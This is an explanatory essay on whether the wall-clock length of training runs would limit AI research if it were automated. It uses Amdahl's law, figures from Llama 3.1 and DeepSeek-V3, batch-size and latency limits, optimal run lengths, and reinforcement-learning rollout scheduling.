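# Training time and small-scale experiments as limits on the speed of AI research

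## The research cycle and the objection from training time

Research on artificial intelligence is mostly experimental. Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether an idea for a better model will work, so they train a model with the change and see how it performs. Training takes from minutes for a toy model to months for the largest models, and researchers have to wait for at least part of it before they know what to try next.

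The wait for training runs matters more as AI systems take over the rest of the work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from the AI company Anthropic. By May 2026, AI systems wrote over 80% of the code the company approved, and the share of its research and development that they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in the year to 26% in August. If that share approached 100%, the thinking and programming could go much faster. Some people argue that overall progress could not, because training runs would still take just as long. Others expect that much better researchers would need fewer and shorter runs.

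### How a research project runs

The research cycle is the loop from an idea through an experiment to the next idea. For example, a researcher might suspect that a model would learn more from the same text if the training program adjusted the model in large steps early on and small steps later. She decides what to compare, writes the code and starts training runs with and without the change. When they finish, she compares the resulting models and checks that any difference is not due to chance or a bug. She might find that the change helped only at the smaller of two model sizes, which gives her the next idea.

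A researcher who thinks and types ten times faster shortens every part of the cycle except the run. A cleverer researcher may also need fewer runs, because she picks more informative experiments and catches bugs before launching. Neither reduces the wall-clock time of a given run (the time elapsed from start to finish, however many chips are working) unless she makes the training program faster.

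The longest runs have usually been pretraining, the first stage in making a language model. For each batch of text, the model predicts each next word, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that make it up) to reduce the average prediction error, called the loss. Each adjustment starts from the parameters the previous one produced, so pretraining consists of many serial steps, each of which must finish before the next can begin. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, such as programming problems, and the training program adjusts it according to how well it did.

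A run's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that its chips perform. It measures the amount of work rather than the time taken, so the same number of FLOP takes half as long on chips that perform them twice as fast.

Two regularities affect how much researchers can learn without a large training run. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, that relates the loss or some other score to compute, model size or data. Researchers can use one to estimate the result of a large run from several small ones. Software progress is the fall over time in the training compute that a given capability requires, thanks to better algorithms or data. By the figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a language model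 from 2019, by a factor of 700 by 2026, which is a halving about every nine months.

### The objection and the reply

Both sides accept that AI research already feeds on its own products. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI has had feedback loops of this kind for a long time, and today's researchers write much of the code for the next model with the help of the current one. People are still part of the loop. Taking them out would speed up the parts that they do, and the objection concerns the part that they do not do. Set out as an argument, it runs:

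1. Advances in AI build on the results of earlier experiments, so at least some research cycles have to follow one another.
2. Each of those cycles contains a training run of some length in wall-clock time.
3. Automated researchers shorten the thinking, the programming and the analysis, but not the run.
4. So a chain of such cycles can never take less time than the runs in it, however able the researchers become.

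Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, holds a broader version of this view. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that adding more AI agents to a research problem yields diminishing returns, until the intuition of the best few researchers and the time needed to run experiments limit progress. He still expects rapid improvement, but not runaway improvement.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue the other side at length in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, while the stock of chips stays fixed. Eth and Davidson grant that training runs could slow such an explosion, but they argue that the runs could be shortened and that researchers can learn some things without long ones.

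They reply first that researchers could run small experiments that use little compute, often called proxy experiments, and extrapolate the results to large models. OpenAI did something like this when it forecast certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. With plenty of automated labour, a laboratory could also check each experiment's design for flaws before launching it, watch every run and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. Some experiments might become unnecessary because researchers could predict the results. Chan and colleagues note that, in some settings, AI systems already outperform human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed.

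Eth and Davidson argue that large training runs could also be shortened. If a run takes two months and better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, the laboratory could finish in a third of the time and still have a factor of 10 left for making the model larger. They add that the length of today's runs is a compromise between finishing early and other considerations, such as the price of compute, and that faster progress would shift the balance towards finishing early. Laboratories could also rely on improvements that need little training, such as better prompts or better software around an existing model.

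None of this refutes the argument from 1 to 4. A chain of ideas that needs a one-hour run at every link still takes at least one hour per link. The reply is about how long that minimum has to be, which depends on how well short runs predict the results of long ones. Eth and Davidson call this an open question, and Chan and colleagues find the evidence on small experiments mixed: extrapolation from very small scales already works for some purposes, but small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at the largest scales.

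### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic behind the objection comes from computer design, where engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If a share *p* of the original time speeds up by a factor *s*, and the rest does not change, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

As *s* grows without limit, *p*/*s* vanishes and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*). The part that stays the same sets the ceiling.

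Suppose a research cycle takes 100 days, of which 70 are human work and 30 are training. (Real projects vary a great deal.) The human share, *p*, is then 0.7. If researchers worked infinitely fast, only the 30 days of training would remain, and the cycle would speed up by a factor of 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If the training run also shrank from 30 days to 3, the cycle would take 3 days and the factor would be about 33.

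| Human work | Training run | Whole cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 days | 30 days | 100 days | 1 |
| 7 days | 30 days | 37 days | 2.7 |
| none | 30 days | 30 days | 3.3 |
| 70 days | 3 days | 73 days | 1.4 |
| 7 days | 3 days | 10 days | 10 |
| none | 3 days | 3 days | 33 |

Cutting the training run to a tenth of its length makes the research cycle only 1.4 times faster if researchers work at human speed, but 10 times faster if they are infinitely fast. An automated laboratory would therefore have much more reason to shorten its runs than a laboratory does today, which gives some support to Eth and Davidson's claim that run lengths would not stay the same.

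Steve Newman brought Amdahl's law into the debate over *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025. *AI 2027* forecast that successive kinds of AI system would multiply the pace of AI research by 5, 25, 250 and eventually 2,000. In his essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Newman objected that AI research consists of many different activities, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and that speed-ups of this size need nearly all of them to go faster. He gave a numerical example in the comments: if there are 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI brings little or no gain on ten of them, then at least 1% of the work stays slow and the whole can speed up by at most 100 times.

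Newman's argument was about activities that are hard to automate, not about training time. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the later systems in *AI 2027* are by definition better than the best people at every task in AI research, so no hard-to-automate task remains to slow them down. Newman accepted this in a follow-up post, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, and withdrew that part of his argument. But this definition does not remove the wait for a training run, because waiting is not a task that an AI system can do better than a person. Greenblatt himself wrote that limits on compute could be very important, and that an argument from bottlenecks had to address them directly and show that there was no way around them.

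He did think there might be a way round this, which is to learn more from each cycle. Amdahl's law, as used here, counts only the days per cycle. *AI 2027* had made the related point that if AI systems chose much better experiments, research could go more than twice as fast even if half of the researchers' time went into implementation that was no faster than before. In the 100-day example, infinitely fast researchers with 30-day runs complete 3.3 times as many cycles in a year. If each run also taught them ten times as much, progress would be 33 times as fast, even though each run still took 30 days.

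No one yet knows how much more researchers could learn from each run. Greenblatt guessed that better judgement and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of compute over 100 times as useful. He supposed that the median employee of an AI company uses compute perhaps a tenth as well as the best one, and extended that gap beyond the human range. Newman conceded that good choices could make up for some slow steps. To reach the largest speed-ups, though, they would have to make up for a great deal. Shorter cycles alone would produce a 2,000-fold speed-up only if the 100-day cycle were cut to 72 minutes.

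### One experiment, a new model and the total supply of compute

Discussions of bottlenecks often conflate the length of a single experiment, the time it takes to train a whole new model, and a laboratory's total compute for experiments, even though these limits have different remedies.

The length of an experiment decides how soon a researcher learns anything from it. Phil Trammell, an economist, puts the problem in terms of serial depth in Trammell (2026), *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*: part of a training run consists of computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments side by side, but in his view only technical advances, such as faster chips, compress each of them. Imagine a laboratory that can run ten one-week experiments at once. If it doubles its chips it can run twenty, and still knows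 nothing new until the week is over. Where ten experiments each depend on the result of the one before, they take ten weeks in either case. (A laboratory can sometimes finish a run sooner by dividing it among more chips, but only up to a point.)

Retraining causes another kind of delay. Even after an experiment shows that a new method works, the AI systems doing the research become no more capable until someone builds the method into a model they can use, which may require training one from scratch. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity separately from the delay before it does so, so the feedback can be strong but slow to arrive. Davidson, in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), puts a current frontier training run at about three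 months and calculates that retraining would slow an acceleration but not prevent it. Chan and colleagues mention that repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training could avoid some of the delay, but they do not know how far that can go.

A laboratory's total supply of compute limits how many experiments it can run and how large they can be. Extra chips ease this limit directly, but faster AI researchers do not, and they may make the shortage worse because they have more ideas to test and themselves run on chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat compute for experiments, for training and for running the AI researchers as separate inputs. Software progress allows more experiments on the same chips by reducing the compute each one needs, provided that experiments need not grow along with the largest models. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu have tried to determine from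 data whether research depends on near-frontier experiments, which use a sizeable fraction of the compute of the largest runs.

Chan and colleagues cite conflicting estimates about compute, but they write that direct evidence is lacking on training runs and other slow processes. Small experiments would help researchers with both limited compute and long waits, since they use few chips and finish early, but they would not by themselves shorten the training of the next full-sized model.

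## A frontier pretraining run: what sets its length

Pretraining a flagship model takes months, far longer than most experiments, partly because the updates to the model have to happen one after another. The length of the run also depends on how large a model the developer chooses to train and how many chips it uses. Using more chips shortens the run, up to a limit. Enough figures are public on two runs from 2024 to estimate how close they came to that limit.

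### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3

Developers often state the size of a run in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour, so dividing the total by the number of chips gives the length of the run. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) puts the training of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B at about 30.84 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used up to 16,384 of these chips. With all of them in use throughout, the run would take about 1,882 hours, or 78 days.

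The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because Meta ran part of the training on 8,192 chips, and the whole run would have taken 157 days on that many. A second calculation gives a similar answer. The run needed 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and each chip performed about 400 trillion operations a second, so 16,384 chips would have needed 67 days of uninterrupted work. Meta reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time, which raises the estimate to at most 75 days.

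The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours for training, including 2.664 million for pretraining. Training therefore lasted about 57 days, about 54 of them spent on pretraining. These figures do not include earlier experiments.

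DeepSeek's numbers are at least physically plausible, though *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions that some people have doubted them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word). At the usual six operations per active parameter per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each chip would have had to perform about 340 trillion operations a second, a little less than Meta got from its own chips.

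Training Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many GPU-hours as training DeepSeek-V3 but only about 1.4 times as long, because Meta used eight times as many chips. The amount of compute in a run is therefore a poor predictor of how long it takes.

DeepSeek could test each idea without waiting two months. To find out whether the model should learn to predict the token after next as well as the next one, the company trained two models on 540 billion tokens each, one with the change and one without. Each needed about 2% of the compute of the final pretraining run, which would have taken roughly a day on the full cluster of 2,048 chips.

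### How many updates a run needs

The training program makes one update for each batch of text, and the updates run one after another. So

length of the run = number of updates × time per update,

and the number of updates is the number of tokens in the training text divided by the number in each batch.

Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens. It began with batches of 4 million tokens, doubled them to 8 million after 252 million tokens, and doubled them again to 16 million after 2.87 trillion. The run took roughly 1.15 million updates, with about 60 in the first phase, 360,000 in the second and 800,000 in the third. DeepSeek raised its batches from about 13 million tokens to 63 million and so needed far fewer updates, though each took longer on its smaller cluster.

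| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | up to 16,384 | 2,048 |
| Pretraining text | 15.6 trillion tokens | 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Largest batch | 16 million tokens | 63 million tokens |
| Updates | about 1.15 million | about 240,000 |
| Length | at least 78 days | 54 days |
| Average time per update | about 6 seconds | about 19 seconds |

The updates must run one after another, but different chips can process different parts of the same batch at the same time. A developer with twice as many chips could double the batch size without changing the time per update, and might then need only half as many updates.

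Whether this works depends on how much a larger batch improves each update. The training program uses the text in a batch to estimate which change to the parameters would reduce the loss on all text, much as a pollster uses a sample to estimate the opinion of a whole population. With a small batch the estimate is noisy, and doubling the batch improves it a good deal. Once the estimate is accurate, adding more text barely improves it.

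Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use an approximation from earlier research for how much one update reduces the loss:

reduction = maximum reduction / (1 + *c*/*b*),

where *b* is the batch size and *c* is the critical batch size. If *b* is much smaller than *c*, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per update. If *b* equals *c*, each update already achieves half of what an infinitely large batch would. Training at this size takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum amount of text, which *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes as a roughly optimal compromise between time and compute. The same formula gives the price of going further:

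| Batch size, as a multiple of the critical size | Updates, as a multiple of the minimum | Text and compute, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Raising the batch size from its critical value to ten times that value would cut the number of updates by less than half and make the run cost more than five times as much. A developer in a great hurry could spend some of that extra money, but no batch size gets the number of updates below the minimum.

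The critical batch size also differs between runs, and it grows during a run. As the model improves, its remaining errors become subtler, and the training program needs more text to detect them. Batches that would be wasteful at the start can therefore be efficient later. (Meta gives a slightly different reason for starting small, which is that small batches made early training more stable.)

In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters to find out what the critical batch size depends on. For each model, they fixed a target loss and counted the updates needed to reach it at different batch sizes. They defined the critical size as the batch size at which a run needs 20% more updates than it would if doubling the batch always halved the number of updates. In the simple formula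 above, this is only about a fifth of *c*, so it marks where returns begin to diminish, and larger batches still reduce the number of updates.

They found that the threshold depends mainly on the amount of training text. It rose when they increased the text and kept the model the same size, but hardly moved when they enlarged the model and kept the text the same. This helps developers shorten large runs, because training on more text lets them use larger batches, so the number of updates grows more slowly than the amount of text.

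*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their result as a formula, with a threshold batch size of 22.91 × *D*^0.47 tokens for a run on *D* tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 36 million tokens, more than twice Meta's largest batch. If Meta had used batches of that size throughout, it would have needed about 430,000 updates, or about 520,000 if the larger batches required the full 20% more updates. With about 44,000 chips, enough to keep each update at six seconds, the run would have lasted 30 to 35 days.

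This estimate extends the formula to hundreds of times more text than Zhang and colleagues trained on, so it could be well off. DeepSeek trained a strong model with batches of 63 million tokens, which is some evidence that the formula does not greatly overestimate the limit, though batches that large may have used some extra compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest that models like DeepSeek-V3, which use only some of their parameters for each token, might tolerate larger batches. If so, DeepSeek's result would not apply to Llama.

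### How fast an update can be

More chips can also make each update faster by dividing the work on a batch into smaller pieces. But two constraints on moving data, latency and bandwidth, eventually limit the speedup. Latency is the minimum time a calculation or a message between chips takes, however small it is. Bandwidth is the amount of data that can pass through a connection each second.

Latency sets an absolute minimum. A language model consists of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. For every update, the batch passes forwards through all the layers to produce predictions, and then the training program works backwards through them to calculate the changes. In the simplified model of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, each layer involves two large multiplications in each direction. An update to a model with *L* layers thus contains 4*L* multiplications that have to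 happen one after another, and if each takes at least a time *t*, then

shortest possible run = 4 × *L* × *t* × number of updates.

They take *t* to be 9 microseconds. The fastest multiplication they measured on an Nvidia A100 chip took about 4.5 microseconds, and communication between chips adds a similar delay.

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so the shortest possible update would take about 4.5 milliseconds, and all 1.15 million updates would take about an hour and a half. Meta's engineers report delays of up to tens of microseconds across their own network, which would raise the minimum total to several hours. Both totals are a tiny fraction of the 78 days the run took. The actual updates took about six seconds each, more than a thousand times the 4.5-millisecond minimum.

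No developer could get a run close to an hour and a half, because bandwidth limits its speed much sooner. When a developer spreads the same batch over more chips, each chip has less to calculate but still has to exchange a lot of data with the others, and eventually the chips spend most of their time waiting for data. Meta saw a mild form of this when it went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips with the same 16-million-token batch. Each chip's speed fell from 430 to 400 trillion operations a second, so doubling the number of chips made training about 1.86 times as fast.

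Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated how large a training run can get on H100 chips. In a three-month run, the chips begin to lose much of their efficiency above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 500 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Latency makes three-month runs above about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP impossible, however many chips the developer has.

Shorter runs reach these limits at smaller sizes. In the paper's formulas, the largest feasible run grows with the square of its duration, so a run that must finish in a tenth of the time can use only a hundredth of the compute. By the same formulas, a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would start to lose efficiency only if it had to finish in less than about four days. To finish that fast, Meta would have needed more than 300,000 H100s.

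Hardware failures would often interrupt training on such a cluster. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of pretraining, most of them due to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, and a single failed chip could force the whole job to restart. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 300,000 chips would be interrupted about every ten minutes. Meta's automated systems handled nearly all of its failures without much human help, but on the larger cluster they would have to get training running again much faster. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph left failures out of their simulation, so their limits are somewhat optimistic.

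The estimates also depend heavily on how fast the critical batch size grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it grows slowly, with the sixth root of training compute. DeepSeek had earlier reported much faster growth, roughly with the cube root. Under that assumption, efficiency would fall at 3 × 10³³ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic. Models with fewer but wider layers would also raise the limit, though they found little good research on how much performance such models lose. They think better connections between chips would raise it by a factor of about 100 at most.

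Even on the cautious assumptions, technical limits would have allowed Meta to finish its run in a few weeks, rather than two and a half months, with several times as many chips. That would have been an expensive way to save time unless Meta had other work for the chips afterwards.

### When a longer run stops paying off

There is also an upper limit on how long a run should last. A developer with a fixed number of chips can always train a larger model by running them for longer, but chips and training methods keep improving in the meantime. Past some length, the developer would do better to start later with the improved chips and methods.

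Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a simple calculation for the research organisation Epoch AI. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and must finish by a date *T*. If it starts at time *S*, it buys the best chips available at *S* and uses them until *T*. Let the compute that a dollar buys per unit of time grow exponentially at a rate *g*. The total compute by the deadline is then proportional to

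e^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*).

Starting later raises the first factor and lowers the second. To find the best starting time, take the derivative with respect to *S* and set it to zero:

e^(*gS*) × [*g*(*T* − *S*) − 1] = 0, so *T* − *S* = 1/*g*.

The best run therefore lasts 1/*g*, whatever the deadline and the budget. The faster things improve, the shorter it is.

The rate *g* can include better software as well as better chips. If the developer must choose a training method at the start, waiting gives it a better method, which has the same effect as more compute. Epoch AI later updated the calculation using estimates that software progress triples the value of a given amount of compute every year and that compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35 a year. As continuous rates these are ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and ln 1.35 ≈ 0.30, which add up to *g* ≈ 1.40 a year, so 1/*g* is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

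Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Much of the uncertainty comes from the rate of software progress, which Epoch AI thinks could plausibly be anywhere from a factor of 2 to a factor of 6 a year. Cunningham and colleagues describe slower progress, with the required compute halving about every nine months. At that rate, the formula gives just under ten months.

Runs slightly shorter or longer than the best length do almost as well. The next table shows the effective compute (compute multiplied by the gain from better software) that runs of different lengths deliver by the same deadline, with the same budget and *g* = 1.40.

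| Length of run | Effective compute, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 28% |
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

A developer who chooses a three-month run gives up a third of the possible effective compute, a moderate loss given that the largest runs have grown several-fold each year.

The best length for a run depends on what the developer can expect to improve. In their original calculation, which assumed slower software progress, Sevilla and colleagues found a best length of 3.6 years if only hardware improves and 1.2 years if software improves too. If the developer's budget also grows quickly, it has more reason to wait before starting, and the best length falls to 6.5 months.

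That last result assumes that the developer buys all its chips before the run starts. A developer that can add chips during the run can start early and still spend the money that comes in later, so a growing budget gives it much less reason to wait. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which budgets grow, chips and software improve, and the developer can upgrade its chips along the way. They found a best length of 10.2 months for that case. Epoch AI left growing budgets out of its updated estimate because it believes that developers can, with some engineering effort, add chips to a run in progress.

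All of these figures are upper limits. A longer run would waste money, but the calculation allows a much shorter one. It also leaves out several things that favour shorter runs. Developers cannot be sure how fast things will improve, so they have reason not to tie up their chips in one long project. A late release also loses them customers and attention. A developer that rents a small part of a cloud company's chips has an even stronger incentive to wait and then use many chips briefly, since renting 1,000 chips for ten days costs about as much as renting 100 for a hundred days.

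### Whether developers follow the model

The 2022 model does a poor job of describing how developers decide. Researchers compared it with 95 past training runs and found that the chips used were on average about two and a half years old at the time, and offered roughly half the compute per dollar of the best chips available. Developers who were delaying runs to buy better chips would not have used these. Some people who trained models said they gave the matter little thought because they could not predict advances in hardware or software well enough to plan around them.

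New generations of chips arrive every one or two years, so delaying a run by a few months often brings no better chips. Chips also keep their value after a run. A company that buys 10,000 of them for a two-month run can use them for the next model, but in the calculation they are worth nothing after the deadline.

Sevilla and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They argued that the formula could hold even if companies didn't plan by it, because those whose runs happened to be close to the best length would produce the most compute-intensive models and overtake the others. The data on old chips also count against this argument, since the pattern was much the same among the larger runs. But the data fit the ceiling itself reasonably well. The longest of the 95 runs lasted six months, which was over the limit set by the strictest version of the model at the time but under the limits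 set by all the others.

### The trend towards longer runs

Epoch AI also examined 38 models released since 2020 that had training time estimates and were among the five largest by training compute when they came out. Training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.3 to 1.5. At this rate, runs would reach the 8.6-month ceiling in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs had contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. When runs stop getting longer, developers will need to add chips faster or accept slower growth in compute.

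The trend implies runs of about seven months for models released in autumn 2026. The durations given so far are all shorter than the trend implies for their dates. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in mid-2024 after a run of at least 78 days, compared with the trend's little over three months. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 at the end of that year after a run of less than two months, compared with nearly four. DeepSeek-V3 is a poor test, though, because it used less than a tenth of Llama's compute and may not have been large enough to count as a frontier model. Davidson's round figure for frontier runs in 2025 is about three months, while the trend implies four and a half for the middle of that year.

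Three cases cannot overturn a trend across 38 models, but they give no sign that runs were close to the ceiling by 2025. The trend also may not hold far into a period when AI systems do much of the research, because the 1.4-fold yearly growth dates from years when software improved at roughly its present speed. Faster improvement would lower the ceiling, and sufficiently fast improvement would reverse the trend towards longer runs.

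Suppose automated researchers made software progress ten times as fast, so that the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third every five weeks instead of every year. The software part of *g* would rise from 1.10 to about 11, and the best length would fall from 8.6 months to about 32 days. A developer who nevertheless trained for three months would finish with a model built on methods that were two and a half generations out of date, if a generation is a threefold improvement. (How much of their efficiency gains developers would spend on shorter runs is part of Davidson's calculation of retraining delays.)

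A 32-day run looks technically feasible even with much more compute than the runs of 2024 used. By the square rule, H100 chips would begin to lose efficiency at about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a run of that length, compared with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a three-month run. The lower figure is still about 65 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The developer would need enough chips to finish in a month, and would also want those chips for experiments and for running the automated researchers. Reinforcement learning might take longer than pretraining by then, and its length depends on different factors.

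## Reinforcement learning on long tasks: what sets the length of a run

Reinforcement learning starts from an existing model, so a developer can improve the model without repeating months of pretraining. But each update depends on how well the model did on tasks, so training has to wait while the model attempts them. During pretraining, Llama 3.1 405B received an update about every six seconds. If a model works on each programming task for eight hours, the simplest form of reinforcement learning can update it at most three times a day.

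### One update, step by step

The Chinese company Xiaomi describes a large RL run in detail in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its report on two models of that name. Each update involves four steps:

1. The training program picks a batch of tasks, and the current model attempts each task several times. Researchers call one complete attempt a rollout. Xiaomi used 1,568 tasks per batch and 16 rollouts per task, or about 25,000 rollouts.
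2. A grader scores each rollout, for example by running tests on the code the model wrote.
3. The training program compares each score with the average for the same task. It then adjusts the parameters to make the choices in the better rollouts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely.
4. The updated model starts on the next batch.

Rollouts on such tasks take a long time because the model works in turns. It writes a command, waits for a computer to run it, reads the result and decides what to do next. Xiaomi's rollouts averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens.

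In the simplest scheme, the training program waits for every rollout in the batch before it updates the model. So

length of the run = number of updates × (time for the slowest rollout + time to score and update).

With 1,000 updates and tasks that take eight hours, the rollouts alone last 8,000 hours, or 333 days. Extra chips would let the model attempt more tasks at once, but each attempt would still take eight hours. (These are hours of the model's own working time. A task that takes a person eight hours may take a model much less.)

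The simplest scheme also wastes chip time when tasks differ in length. Xiaomi drew its tasks from 25 sources, whose average rollout times differed by a factor of 66. If most of a batch finishes in ten minutes but a few rollouts take eight hours, most of the chips sit idle for nearly eight hours.

### Training on slightly outdated rollouts

Developers can avoid much of this waiting with asynchronous training. Some chips generate rollouts continuously, and the training program updates the model whenever enough rollouts have finished. But by the time a long rollout ends, the model that generated it may be several updates old, and the current model might choose differently. Training programs partly correct for this by giving more weight to tokens that the current model is more likely to write than the old one was. If the two models' probabilities for a token differ too much, Xiaomi's program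 ignores that token.

The correction works only up to a point, so developers limit how many updates old a rollout may be, which they call its staleness. This limit creates a new minimum for the length of the run. If rollouts last eight hours and may be at most four updates old, the program can make at most four updates in eight hours. In general,

shortest possible run = number of updates × time for the longest rollout / maximum staleness.

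The 1,000 updates would then take at least 83 days instead of 333, or 42 days with a limit of eight. The developer would also need enough chips to run four or eight batches of rollouts at once.

Limits of this size have worked in practice. Xiaomi used a limit of four. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) found that limits of four and eight worked equally well for a model learning to solve math problems. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept training stable for 6,000 updates at a staleness of four with a small model, and for 1,450 updates at a staleness of eight with a 30-billion-parameter model. It also used a single rollout per task, so no rollout had to wait for others on the same task.

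Measured speed-ups are smaller than in the eight-hour example. *AsyncWebRL* (2026) reports that its asynchronous system trained web-browsing agents 2.4 to 2.9 times as fast as the fastest earlier open system, though part of the gain came from handling screenshots more efficiently. Overlapping the work removes idle time but does not make busy chips produce rollouts any faster.

A developer could get below the minimum by discarding the slowest rollouts. However, *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that discarding the stalest rollouts may remove a disproportionate share of the harder problems, because these tend to take longer. Miles, a system described by LMSYS (2026), lets the user decide which rollouts to keep, retry or reject. *DORA* (2026) proposes running several versions of the model side by side, so that the developer doesn't have to finish or abandon long rollouts at each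 update.

Even when no rollouts are deliberately discarded, quick tasks can crowd out slow ones because they finish first. Xiaomi therefore starts more rollouts from its slow sources and sets a quota for each source in every batch. The first batch after a start took about 1.8 times as long to fill as a batch in continuous operation, so Xiaomi reused some stored rollouts from slow sources to shorten the wait.

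### Fewer, larger updates

The 333 days in the example also depend on the assumption of 1,000 updates. Xiaomi's published timeline shows only 30 updates, which appear to be the whole run. During RL, the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4% to 72.6%. Thirty updates on eight-hour tasks would take only ten days, even if every update waited for the slowest rollout.

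A developer who makes fewer updates needs more rollouts for each one, and as in pretraining, enlarging the batch eventually helps less and less. Xiaomi saw diminishing returns in early experiments with AdamW, a common method of calculating the parameter changes. It switched to a variant of another method, Muon, which earlier research had found to waste less data at large batch sizes.

It is unclear how much 30 updates would achieve in other cases. Xiaomi's model could solve more than half of the benchmark's tasks before RL began. A model that has to learn a skill almost from scratch may need many more updates, since it cannot practise the later parts of a task until it can get through the earlier ones.

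### Shorter and faster rollouts

Developers can also interrupt rollouts. Xiaomi pauses the unfinished ones when a batch is complete and has the updated model continue them. This keeps long tasks from holding up the others, but it doesn't shorten the long tasks themselves. The updated model must also reprocess everything in a paused rollout before continuing it, and several versions of the model may each generate part of a long rollout.

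A hard limit on the length of each rollout caps the time it can take, but risks losing the tasks that need more time. Khatri and colleagues made their model stop thinking after 10,000 to 12,000 tokens by inserting an instruction to give its final answer. Some rollouts still ran out of space before they reached an answer. When these made up 10–15% of the total, training usually became unstable, and performance did not recover without intervention.

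Some long rollouts are inefficient. *AsyncWebRL* stopped dividing each rollout's contribution to the training formula by its length. The agents then needed fewer steps to reach the same reward, which made each update 1.8 times as fast. Xiaomi gave successful rollouts a lower score if they were much longer than other successful ones on the same task.

Speculative decoding can also speed up text generation. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. Xiaomi trained a new draft model partly on rollouts from early in the RL run, and the large model accepted about 31% more tokens at a time than with the previous drafting method. A later version with lower-precision arithmetic raised throughput on long texts by about 10% over Xiaomi's baseline.

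Faster generation doesn't shorten the time the model spends waiting for tests, websites or other programs. If six of the eight hours are spent generating text and two waiting, a model that generates text ten times as fast still needs 2.6 hours. *ARL-Tangram* (2026) points out that running code and grading often require separate machines outside the training cluster, and that existing systems use these machines inefficiently because they reserve them for entire rollouts.

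### Learning without completing the whole task

Many RL systems give a rollout a single score at the end and apply it to everything the model did. A pass or fail after eight hours of work contains little information about which decisions were good. More detailed scores could let the model learn more from the same rollout.

Xiaomi tried this by having a grading model compare the rollouts on each programming task and rank the solutions that passed the tests. In a comparison on the smaller model, with batches of 128, the version trained with these rankings kept improving up to update 52. Without the rankings, rollouts grew longer and more of them hit the length limit, which made further improvement difficult. Grading accounted for 12.7% of the cost of the larger model's RL run.

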